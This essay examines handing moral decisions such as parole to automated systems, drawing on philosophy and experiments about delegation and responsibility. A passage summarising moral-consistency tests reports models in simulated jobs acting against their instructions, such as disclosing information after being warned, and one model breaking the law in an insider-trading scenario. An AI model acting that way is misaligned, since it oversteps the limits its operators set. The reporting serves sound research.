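# Outsourcing moral decisions to automated systems: how it harms those who decide and those who are decided about

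## What it means to hand a moral decision to a machine

Courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Armies use it to pick out possible targets, hospitals to rank patients, and benefits agencies to approve or stop payments. People used to make all of these decisions, and in many cases a person still signs them. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued for more than sixty years about what, if anything, goes wrong when that person hands over some or all of the decision to a machine. Much of the argument concerns error and bias, but part of it concerns harms that would remain even if the machine always gave the right answer, both to the people who hand over the decisions and to the people the decisions are about.

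A moral decision settles what happens to someone's serious interests and requires weighing values as well as facts. Deciding whether to release a prisoner early is a moral decision, because someone has to weigh his liberty against the safety of strangers, and facts alone can't determine how much each is worth. Calculating when his sentence ends is not, because the answer follows from the statute and the calendar.

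### Advice, sign-off and full automation

Delegation means letting a system advise on, recommend or make a decision that a person would otherwise make. How much of the decision stays with the person depends on which of these the system does.

When a system only advises, it supplies information and a person makes the decision. The philosopher Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, describes such a system as a sort of "epistemic plug" in someone's reasoning. She imagines a person who must decide whether to adopt an animal that she cannot see. A classifier with a high reported success rate gives her the likelihood, as a percentage, that the animal is a dog. She does not know that every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow, and that the classifier relies on the background to tell wolves from dogs. She still has to choose whether to adopt the animal, and to decide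 how sure she must be before she takes it home to her family. No percentage can settle how sure she must be, but she has to decide that using a figure whose basis she does not know.

Under human sign-off, the system produces a verdict ("refuse", "treat", "detain"), and a person formally approves or overrides it. In an example from Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, equipment on an MQ-9 Reaper drone finds and tracks a target and proposes it to the human operator. In full automation, the verdict takes effect without anyone's approval, as when software stops a benefit payment and no official reads the file until someone complains.

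The boundaries are often unclear in practice. A percentage labelled "high risk" is nominally advice, but a busy official may well treat it as a recommendation. The philosopher Susienka (2026) observes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that American courts have frequently used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as a stand-alone tool, though nobody intended it to be one.

### One parole decision, from design to outcome

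In a hypothetical case, a parole board must decide whether to release Daniel Marsh, who has served six years of a ten-year sentence for robbery. The state's corrections department has bought a risk-assessment system from a software company. By the time the board opens Marsh's file, several people he will never meet have made choices that affect his future.

Officials at the department made the first of these decisions when they chose what the system should predict. The board cares about harm to the public, but no database records that. The officials chose arrest for any offence within three years, rather than conviction for a violent offence, because arrests are plentiful and quick to count. That choice gives a shoplifting arrest the same weight as an arrest for a stabbing, and it counts against people who live where the police make the most arrests.

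The company's data scientists took twenty years of the state's records and had to decide which facts about a prisoner the system could use: his age at first arrest, his drug history, the neighbourhood he would go home to, whether his father had been in prison. Including the neighbourhood may make the forecast more accurate, but it also counts Marsh's street against him. Even with more data, they would have had to make these choices, since, as Susienka points out, the more widespread an injustice is, the more likely a model is to pick up its pattern from the records. Somebody has to decide what to label, discount or leave out, and that takes ethical reasoning as well as technical skill.

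The department and the company then agreed on a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, above which the board's screen shows "detain".

The system then compared the entries in Marsh's file with the old records and put his risk of arrest at 27%. Officials and data scientists had already made the value choices behind that score, and nobody made a new one when the system calculated it.

Last, the board members had to choose whether to adopt the "detain" verdict on the screen for Marsh, which is a value choice even if it takes them thirty seconds. If the system is well calibrated, a score of 27% means that about 27 of every 100 prisoners with entries like Marsh's go on to be arrested. A board would be foolish to ignore the difference between a 2% risk and a 90% risk, so Susienka goes too far when she objects that probability tells us nothing about any individual case. Her better point is that Marsh deserves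 a judgment about his own case, while the score describes people who resemble him in a few recorded respects.

If the system had only advised the board members that the risk was 27%, they would have had to decide for themselves how much risk is too much. Because it made a recommendation, the people who chose the 20% threshold made that decision instead.

### The arithmetic of the cut-off

A parole board can go wrong in two ways. It can hold someone who would have stayed out of trouble (wrongful detention), or it can free someone who goes on to offend (wrongful release). Let *a* stand for the harm of a wrongful detention, *b* for the harm of a wrongful release, and *p* for the probability that the prisoner offends if the board lets him go. If the board detains him, it does harm *a* with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm of detention is (1 − *p*)*a*. If it releases him, the expected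 harm is *pb*. Detention therefore has the lower expected harm when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, the figure in Marsh's case. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%. Marsh, at 27%, stays in prison under the 20% rule and is released under either of the other two. The facts about him are the same under all three rules, which differ only in the weight someone has given to his liberty against a stranger's safety.

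If 1,000 prisoners had Marsh's score, the 20% rule would keep them all in prison, although about 730 of them would not have been arrested if released. Anyone who accepts the four-to-one weighting must also accept that result.

Better engineering does not remove the judgment. A designer who aims for the fewest mistakes has in effect chosen a 50% threshold, because counting mistakes treats them all alike. Many designers have other aims. Susienka describes a bank that uses a credit model to rule out risky borrowers, even if it also rules out some who would have repaid. The bank has decided that turning away a good customer costs it little. That may be true, but the customer may lose a lot.

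The formula rests on a further judgment, which is to count no harm when the board detains a man who would have offended. Arguably, another year in a cell is bad for him whatever he would have done outside. With that harm as *c*, the cut-off rises to *a*/(*a* + *b* − *c*). If *c* is as large as *a*, and *b* is still four times *a*, the cut-off moves from 20% to 25%. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all equal, it reaches 100% and the board never has grounds to detain anyone. A person who thinks release should depend on what a prisoner has done, not on a forecast, will reject the calculation whatever numbers go into it.

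A board that goes by instinct also trades one kind of error against the other, but at a rate nobody can inspect. The system's advantage is that its figure of 20% is written down, so people can challenge it, provided the department publishes it and admits that it is a moral judgment. Susienka thinks automation tends instead to make the output look objective, because the people who read it are far removed from the designers and can't see how many people shaped it.

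### Two meanings of "moral outsourcing"

Writers use the phrase "moral outsourcing" for two different things. *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, uses it to mean passing a decision with moral consequences from a human to a machine. This is delegation, and the worry is about who makes the decision.

The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury uses the phrase "moral outsourcing" differently. In an interview for Signal, *human intelligence at the core* (2023), she says that she coined it in a TEDx talk, and she applies it to companies that deliberately talk about AI as if it were alive and making decisions, in order to shift responsibility to the machine. Her example is a group of engineers who built a facial recognition system and then said they did not really know what it did, because it was making the decisions. Chowdhury says this is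 untrue because people programmed the system to optimise for certain outcomes, and the result is no more the AI's fault than a crash is the car's. In 2026, on the podcast Future Around & Find Out, she still insisted that "AI isn't doing anything" and that people are to blame for layoffs and refusals of medical cover. *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, by the journalist Malik (2023), discusses the same theme using the arrest of Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia stopped on Louisiana warrants for two thefts in New Orleans, in a case that depended on facial recognition.

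Chowdhury has also used the phrase more loosely. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that she described people who feel like cogs and pass responsibility to the whole organisation, which can happen without anyone calling a machine alive.

Delegation and blame-shifting can occur separately. A parole board may delegate and then answer publicly for every result, while an executive may blame software for redundancies he planned himself. Marsh's case could involve both. Chowdhury's account fits most of it, because officials picked the target, data scientists picked the data, and the two groups together picked 20%. If the department tells Marsh that "the algorithm" turned him down, it is blaming a machine for choices its own staff and contractors made. Chowdhury's account fits full automation less well, because there people choose a rule for all prisoners and nobody considers whether to apply it to Marsh.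 People made the general value choices, but perhaps nobody made the decision about him in particular.

### Wiener, Weizenbaum and the debate since 2004

People worried about handing moral decisions to machines well before today's automated systems existed. Schwarz traces one version of this worry to the philosopher Günther Anders, who in 1956 described computers as "electronic conscience automatons" that take over responsibility for decisions while the human stands aside, relieved. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made the technical case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours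 of play. He argued that such methods leave designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. Machines also work faster than people can follow, so human criticism may come too late to make a difference. He imagined a machine that had learned from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the nation. He wrote that people who start a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

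That warning applies to Marsh on a small scale, since the department wanted less harm but asked for fewer arrests. It also somewhat complicates Chowdhury's position, because engineers who say they do not know how their system reached a verdict may be telling the truth. Not knowing this does not excuse the goal they chose, but it makes it harder to say who should answer for a verdict nobody foresaw.

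Wiener's remedy was to be careful about purposes. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, went further and said some decisions should stay with people however well a machine performs. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). He objected to the grounds of the decision, so a higher success rate would not remove the objection. His reason was that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so nobody should give them "tasks that demand wisdom" (quoted in Berry 2024, *Judging Computation*). Just Tech's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, links this to a distinction between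 deciding, which is computation that a programmer can in the end write down, and choosing, which takes judgment and draws on emotion among other things. Someone who thinks judgment is itself a complicated computation will reject that distinction, and philosophers still dispute whether a machine could judge morally.

Weizenbaum also complained, in another passage that Berry quotes, from 1972, that no human is responsible any longer for the machine's output, so there is no basis for challenging it. In a review that Fujita (2023) reposted, Bruce Buchanan reports the 1976 book's related claim that managers, physicians and other decision-makers do not feel responsible for the consequences of decisions that programs make. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about responsibility for learning machines in 2004, and Susienka credits him with the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine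 causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

### The decision-maker and the affected person

A responsibility gap opens only when something has gone wrong. Susienka examines what is missing even when nothing has gone wrong, and she distinguishes two groups of people who may suffer from its absence.

One is the affected person, here Marsh. Suppose the system is right about him and every expert would have reached the same verdict. Susienka argues that he still has a complaint if no one has considered what four more years in prison mean for his life and endorsed the decision as their own. She calls doing so "bearing the moral weight", and she thinks anyone in Marsh's position is owed it simply as a person. A non-moral system could not provide it. Such a system produces verdicts but cannot understand moral reasons, care about them or answer for what it does. If the verdict is wrong,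 Marsh also becomes a victim and loses years of his life. If the board instead frees a man who goes on to attack a stranger, the stranger is the victim.

The other group, the decision-makers, is harmed more gradually. Susienka argues that, over many days of pressing "approve", people who no longer make hard judgments lose some of the capacity to make them and stop thinking of the results as their responsibility. She extends the point to citizens, who share responsibility for their society's laws and punishments. Decision-makers usually have some say in whether to delegate, though an employer may leave them little. Marsh has no say, and he may not even know that the board used a score.

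## Whether a machine can make a moral judgment

Susienka's complaint on Marsh's behalf assumes that a risk-assessment system cannot do what a conscientious parole board does. The system can produce a moral verdict, such as "detain", but on the usual view, judging also requires noticing the reasons for and against keeping a man in prison, weighing them, and deciding on the basis of them.

Critics of machine judgment make two claims. One is that a machine cannot be a full moral agent, someone who understands what is at stake and answers for the decision. The other, stronger claim is that a machine cannot even do the right thing reliably, whatever goes on inside it. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, calls machines that could reliably do the right thing "functionally moral systems" and observes that critics do not always make clear which claim they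 are defending. If the stronger claim is true, Marsh may well get a wrong answer, but if machines only fall short of full moral agency, his answer may be perfectly good and the problem is something other than the answer itself.

### Rules and reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against letting autonomous weapons choose whom to kill. They hold that moral decisions take judgment, which no set of rules can replace, and that a computer works by following rules, so it will sometimes make moral mistakes that a person of good judgment would avoid. Even philosophers who favor principles tend to agree that rules can't replace judgment. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and followers of Kant need judgment to decide what the duty to help others requires on a given day. Applying a rule against shooting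 people who surrender also takes judgment, for example when a man has one arm half raised and may or may not be surrendering.

Language models make the part about computers harder to defend. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Whatever it has picked up about cruelty or fairness is stored in billions of numerical weights, not in a list of ethical rules. If judgment is a knack that people acquire from cases, this training is at least closer to how they acquire it. A defender can reply that the weights are themselves a very long rule. But then the claim that no rule captures morality has to hold even for rules that nobody could write down or read, and Mill's point about exceptions doesn't show that it does.

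In another argument, the three philosophers grant that the machine makes no moral mistakes. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to fight, even if he killed exactly the people a decent soldier would have killed. The philosophers say that acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act, and that a machine has no such attitudes. Recruiting sociopaths as a matter of policy is also different from failing to screen out a few, as armies do now. The three accept that a large enough improvement in accuracy could outweigh this objection.

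Some of the unease about the soldier probably comes from suspecting that he will one day misbehave, and that part fades if he certainly won't. The paper's argument was also made with narrow systems in mind, ones that could not play chess or diagnose an illness. A language model can do both, and can write out considerations for and against a verdict before giving it. This does not prove that the model treats those considerations as reasons, but someone who denies that it does needs a fuller argument than the one that was enough for a targeting system.

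### Adam's father

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man named Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that reproduces, very accurately, the advice a panel of ethicists would give. He does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to work out mortgage payments, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about his car. Brian and Charles have done nothing odd, but Adam seems hardly to have thought at all.

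Sparrow's explanation draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone can solve Brian's sum for him, because the sum is the same whoever does it, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Adam may take advice, but the decision is still his, and any remorse he feels will be about what he did, not what the app computed. Moral advice also gets much of its force from the adviser, who may have sat by such a bed herself and who stands behind her words. A machine has no life of that kind, and no face or voice from which others could tell whether it is serious or glib. It also can't face a dilemma of its own, because nothing it did could leave it with remorse.

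This argument applies equally to language models, because Sparrow's imaginary app learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. It does not show that the app's advice is worse, since in the story the advice matches the panel's. It also fits Adam better than it fits a parole board. Adam is deciding about his own father, while board members hold an office, and Marsh could fairly object if his release depended on the life histories of whoever happened to be on the board. Sparrow can answer that an official who keeps a harmless man locked up should still feel remorse, and that no machine can feel it for him. That seems right, but it is a point about who lives with the decision afterwards, not about the quality of the decision.

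### Pain, rights and duties

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, traces the failure to a lack of feeling. A moral zombie would behave exactly as people do, giving to charity or betraying its friends, without any experience of pleasure or pain. Véliz denies that it would be a moral agent, and she thinks algorithms are in the same position. Her argument has four steps:

1. A moral agent is someone who is accountable to others for what she does.
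2. To be accountable, she must be able to respond to moral reasons.
3. To respond to a reason, and not just an instruction, she must care about it.
4. A being that has never felt anything cannot care, and cannot understand what it means to hurt someone.

A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but on this view her aching arms give it no reason to help, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

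The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because a general acquaintance with pain is enough. A critic will ask why understanding requires any acquaintance with pain if a system can predict what hurts people, explain why it matters and act accordingly. Véliz cites psychopaths, who can be clever and discuss moral arguments without appreciating morality. But researchers disagree about whether psychopaths fail to grasp moral facts or grasp them and don't care. If they do grasp them, feeling is necessary for moral motivation but not for knowing the right answer.

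Véliz also argues that machines will get things wrong, because programmers can give them only stand-ins for moral reasons. A system told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and adding an exception for vaccines would not cover the next case. Current language models don't make that mistake, but they are trained on what human raters approve of, which is also a stand-in. Her claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons is also out of date. People change chatbots' answers every day by arguing with them. But they can also change an answer by rewording the question, so it is hard to know whether the reasons or just the wording made the difference.

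Her more important worry, like Chowdhury's, is that calling algorithms agents lets people shift blame onto them. That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine is an agent.

The philosopher Linda Eggert begins with the principles that govern harming. On the standard view, one person's right not to be harmed corresponds to other people's duty not to harm her, and only someone who can recognise a duty can have one. A self-driving car or an autonomous weapon can harm people with considerable independence, but it has no duties in the ordinary sense. If it kills an innocent person and no human has breached a duty, it is hard to say that anyone has violated her rights.

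Eggert considers three responses and finds none satisfactory. People could treat the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike, but the victim seems to have a stronger claim to redress than that. They could say that rights can be violated without anyone breaching a duty, as Judith Thomson once argued, but then a falling boulder could violate rights. Or they could program the machine to act as if it had duties. The machine would then comply without knowing it was under any constraint. It would also lack what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, which includes noticing the moral features of a situation, reasoning about them when the situation is new, and wanting to get the decision right.

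A language model can at least imitate the noticing and the reasoning, so Eggert's objection to it rests mostly on the wanting. The puzzle about duties, which doesn't concern the quality of the output, has a simple answer in many cases. In Marsh's case, the officials who chose the 20% cut-off had duties to him, whether or not the software did. Eggert leaves open which decisions require moral receptiveness, though she thinks sentencing may well require it and sorting recycling does not.

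### Judging by what the machine does

Functionalists identify a capacity by what it does, as biologists identify a heart by its pumping of blood. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, apply this to values, which on their account rank possible outcomes and motivate choices. An artificial agent has to rank its options to choose, so its designers can build honesty or fairness into the ranking. They cite experiments with text-based games in which agents with a model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one. This is good evidence that designers can improve a machine's conduct, but weaker evidence that the machine holds values, because a chess program also ranks its moves and nobody thinks it cares about its pieces.

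Ordinary readers often like the moral advice that language models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. This is a difficulty for Sparrow, who thinks advice carries little weight when the adviser has not lived a life, although he could reply that the raters were wrong to trust the model.

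In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which, and they rated GPT-4's higher. Such ratings measure how a text strikes its readers. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style and points out that the human answers came from undergraduates. A model's agreement with people can also look closer than it is. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human ones but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

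### Testing for moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They ask for models to be tested for competence, which is a harder test than performance. A model trained on thousands of discussions of a dilemma may perform well on it without being competent.

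*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports the most optimistic recent result. It re-examines MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with marking schemes in which philosophers listed what a good analysis should include. Strong models had earned only about 60 to 75% under those schemes. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had. The schemes from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. Zhu and Lazar also concluded that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were worded too narrowly by the benchmark's own standard, and rewriting those criteria raised the models' average score from 70.9 to 89.3.

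These figures should be read with caution. GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, proposed the rewrites, and another model did the marking. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that a model can cover most of them by listing many familiar considerations. Zhu and Lazar say their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

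Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did not ask whether a model's verdicts were correct. They asked whether the verdicts were consistent enough to count as a policy at all. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in charge of three simulated jobs:

- **Chemical leak:** an engineer asks the model to intervene, but its instructions say to wait for approval.
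- **Sales call:** the model can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost.
- **Financial service:** a customer asks a direct question about data policy, and the model has instructions to send a link instead.

The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings that kept every morally relevant fact the same, and at five levels of stakes. In the sales call, for instance, the price rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They also ran versions in which an added fact settled the matter, because everyone involved then wanted the same thing and the rules allowed it. In total, they ran each model 10,500 times.

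Each model received four scores. Stability measured whether its verdict stayed the same when the dilemma was reworded. Monotonicity measured whether its verdicts moved in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rose. Decisiveness measured how far the model was from an even split between acting and not acting. If it acts in a proportion *p* of runs, its decisiveness at that level of stakes is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when it always or never acts, 0.64 when it acts nine times in ten, and 0 when it acts half the time. The fourth score measured whether it chose the agreed option once the case no longer posed a dilemma. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four, so a zero on any one makes it zero.

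No model did well on all three jobs, and the averages ran from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a swing of more than 50 points in at least one case. Doing well on one job did not predict doing well on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the financial service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive about telling the financial customer what he asked, but it sometimes still told him after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and he had said he would rather read the policy online.

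If a clerk's choice of words can change the machine's answer from "release" to "detain", the machine is not responding to Marsh's case. But Libert and colleagues tested only three scripted situations and no people, so their results cannot show that a human official would be more consistent. Consistency is also easier to achieve than judgment. Several smaller models scored very highly on the leak by siding with the engineer however bad the spill was, and a one-line rule could do nearly as well. Not every model is unstable, either. In a separate insider-trading scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused to break the law at every randomness setting, while DeepSeek V3.1 went from breaking it in 5% of runs to 53% as the setting rose.

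*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for eight models. Adding morally irrelevant noise to a case changed how many moral features the models listed, but hardly changed what those features were. Perhaps models identify much the same considerations each time but weigh them inconsistently. The two studies used different tasks, however, so they can't establish this.

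### A machine that always agrees with a good judge

Suppose engineers solve all of these problems and build a machine that always gives the verdict a good human judge would give, in new cases as well as familiar ones, and however the clerk words the file. Marsh's case goes to the machine and to a good judge, and both give the verdict "detain".

The arguments that predict mistakes fail against this machine because its verdicts are right. It doesn't matter whether morality fits into rules or whether training uses stand-ins for moral reasons. The machine also lacks the instability that Libert and colleagues found. The claim that nobody could ever build such a machine is a prediction about error, so it needs evidence of error.

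The argument about acting for the right reasons still holds, because matching a judge's verdicts does not show that the machine cares about Marsh's liberty or a stranger's safety. Other benefits could outweigh this objection, however. Sparrow's argument still holds as a claim about ownership, because the machine can't regret keeping Marsh in prison, so either a person takes ownership of the decision or nobody does. Véliz's argument holds if moral understanding requires feeling, and no number of correct verdicts could settle whether it does. Eggert's puzzle about rights mostly doesn't arise when the detention is justified, since nobody has violated Marsh's rights. It does arise when even the right decision harms an innocent person, as when a lawful strike kills a bystander. Her point about wanting to get the decision right applies in both cases.

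None of these arguments alone shows that the machine has harmed Marsh. Showing harm also requires a claim about what people owe him, such as Susienka's appeal to recognition respect, the respect owed to anyone simply as a person.

The machine in this case matches a good judge only in her verdicts. She also explains the decision to the prisoner, listens to his objections, and may apologise years later if she comes to think she was wrong. A functionalist will say that a machine that matched her in everything she does would lack nothing, but can agree that one that matches only her verdicts is not yet doing her job.

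## How delegation lowers the decision-maker's sense of responsibility

People who use a machine to make a decision may feel that it has taken responsibility for the decision, even if no machine can. A parole board member who reads Marsh's file and votes to keep him in prison knows that she made the decision. If the screen already shows "detain" and she only has to agree, she may feel that the system made most of it. Researchers call this responsibility shifting. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on whether machines make it easier and whether people behave worse as a result.

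### Distance and vagueness

Even when nobody punishes them for doing wrong, people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or cruel, or having others see them that way. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, call this the moral cost of an act. Delegation can lower this cost in two ways.

Delegation can make people feel less responsible for a decision in two ways. It distances them from the act, so a landlord who sends an agent to evict a family does not have to stand at the door himself. It also lets them ask for a result without saying how to get it. *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with researchers, contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to keep the tax bill down and then ignoring how they do it. If the agent lies, the taxpayer can say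 that he never asked for that, and may even believe it. Economists call this room for excuses "moral wiggle room".

Delegation can lower a person's sense of responsibility even when no machine is involved. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people who passed a decision to another person acted more selfishly, and onlookers punished them less for it. Passing the decision to a machine may not have as strong an effect. People don't blame a hammer for an assault, and if they see software as a tool too, using it should leave their responsibility unchanged. But software also gives verdicts that its users can't predict or explain, which makes excuses easier to find.

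### A choice between two charities

Hüholt and Szech tested this by offering 5,639 people a choice between two charities. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. Participants could switch to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. They could also delegate the choice, but then they would never learn what the delegate chose. Some could delegate to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy, and others to an AI that the researchers did not describe. The researchers made the chosen donation for one participant in ten.

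In the first experiment, on 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a person. The second experiment used much larger samples, matched to the German and American populations on age, gender and, in America, ethnicity. In that experiment, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a person.

In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI. But more people delegated to the AI, so the number who gave this reason was nearly the same, 12 for the person and 13 for the AI, with about 400 people in each group. The AI's extra users mostly said it would make a better decision. About 30 people gave this reason for choosing the AI, and one gave it for choosing the human delegate.

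They had no grounds for thinking so, because the researchers had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. It was therefore built to choose much as another participant would. Hüholt and Szech suspect that many of these people believed in the AI because the belief was convenient. A person who passes a moral choice to a stranger has little excuse, since the stranger is no better qualified, but if she passes it to an AI, she can tell herself that she has consulted an expert.

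To test this, Hüholt and Szech told half the participants in their second experiment that the decision was hypothetical and no charity would receive anything. If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more when the donation is real. Delegation to the AI did rise, from 25.9% when the donation was hypothetical to 29.7% when it was real, but delegation to a human fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted the fall. They suggest that when the choice is real and a person has to make it, people feel they should make it themselves. This explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result.

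Participants also rated the AI's ability to make moral decisions from 1 to 5. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. An honest opinion about an AI's ability shouldn't depend on whether one's own decision is real, so Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjusted their opinion to suit themselves.

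The effect is small, and even the higher average is below the middle of the scale. Another, less cynical explanation is that people who had a real decision and an AI on offer had more reason to think about what the AI could do, and some may have sincerely come to think better of it. People with a human delegate had no reason to think about AI until the question appeared. The ratings also came after the decision, so they can't show whether talking themselves into trusting the AI led people to delegate or came afterwards.

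People who delegated reported feeling less responsible. Their ratings were about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and the gap was about a quarter of a point larger with the AI than with a person. But participants chose whether to delegate, and Hüholt and Szech leave open whether those who felt less responsible to begin with were readier to do it. They have firmer evidence that people didn't delegate merely out of indifference, because those who found the choice very difficult delegated far more often (41%) than those who found it very easy (17%).

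### Judging from outside

These results seem to contradict a well-known finding that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants. In one, which is similar to Marsh's case, about 240 people read about parole decisions made either by a supercomputer called CompNet or by a committee of experts and community representatives. They rated how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to decide, from 1 to 5. The committee scored 3.42 and CompNet 1.80.

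Participants also preferred a doctor to a machine for deciding on risky surgery for an injured child, and a colonel to a machine for ordering a missile strike. They still preferred a human when the decision turned out well, so they were not just expecting the machine to make mistakes. They objected partly because they thought machines could neither think fully nor feel. When the machine only advised and a person decided, they objected less.

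The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants kept the decision, whichever delegate they were offered. Their human delegate was also an unknown member of the public, while Bigman and Gray compared the machine with a committee, a doctor and an officer. Someone could easily prefer a parole board to a computer but still prefer a computer to a stranger. Attitudes may also have changed, since Bigman and Gray's participants answered years before most people had used a chatbot.

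Still, judging a decision is probably different from having to make it. Bigman and Gray's participants had nothing to decide, so they had no responsibility to hand over to a machine. Hüholt and Szech describe a study of an imaginary layoff decision in which some managers were willing to leave the choice to an AI, while the people who stood to lose their jobs preferred a human. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was relief from responsibility. Hüholt and Szech also cite evidence that people hold an AI more responsible when they have done wrong with its help than when others have done the same. A board member might therefore object to a computer deciding her brother's parole and still feel relieved when it decides Marsh's.

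How an institution describes the machine's job may also matter. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found across five studies that people rated an AI above a human when its job was to enforce moral rules that others had already settled. Participants thought a machine would have no ulterior motives. A department can use this by telling the public that its software only applies the parole policy. In Marsh's case that would be only half true, since nobody had settled whether the policy was fair to him.

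### Cheating at dice through a machine

The charity experiment gave participants no selfish reason to delegate, since neither donation cost them anything. Köbis and colleagues studied what happens when people can profit from dishonesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them. Participants were paid the number reported for each roll in cents. Honest reports would earn 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

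| Who reports | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enters each roll | About 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | States what it should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A machine with training data | Picks one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Sets a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

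In the first study, 597 participants had to use the method the researchers assigned them. In the second, of 801 people, those offered a machine could still report for themselves, and the pattern among those who used the machine was almost the same as in the first study.

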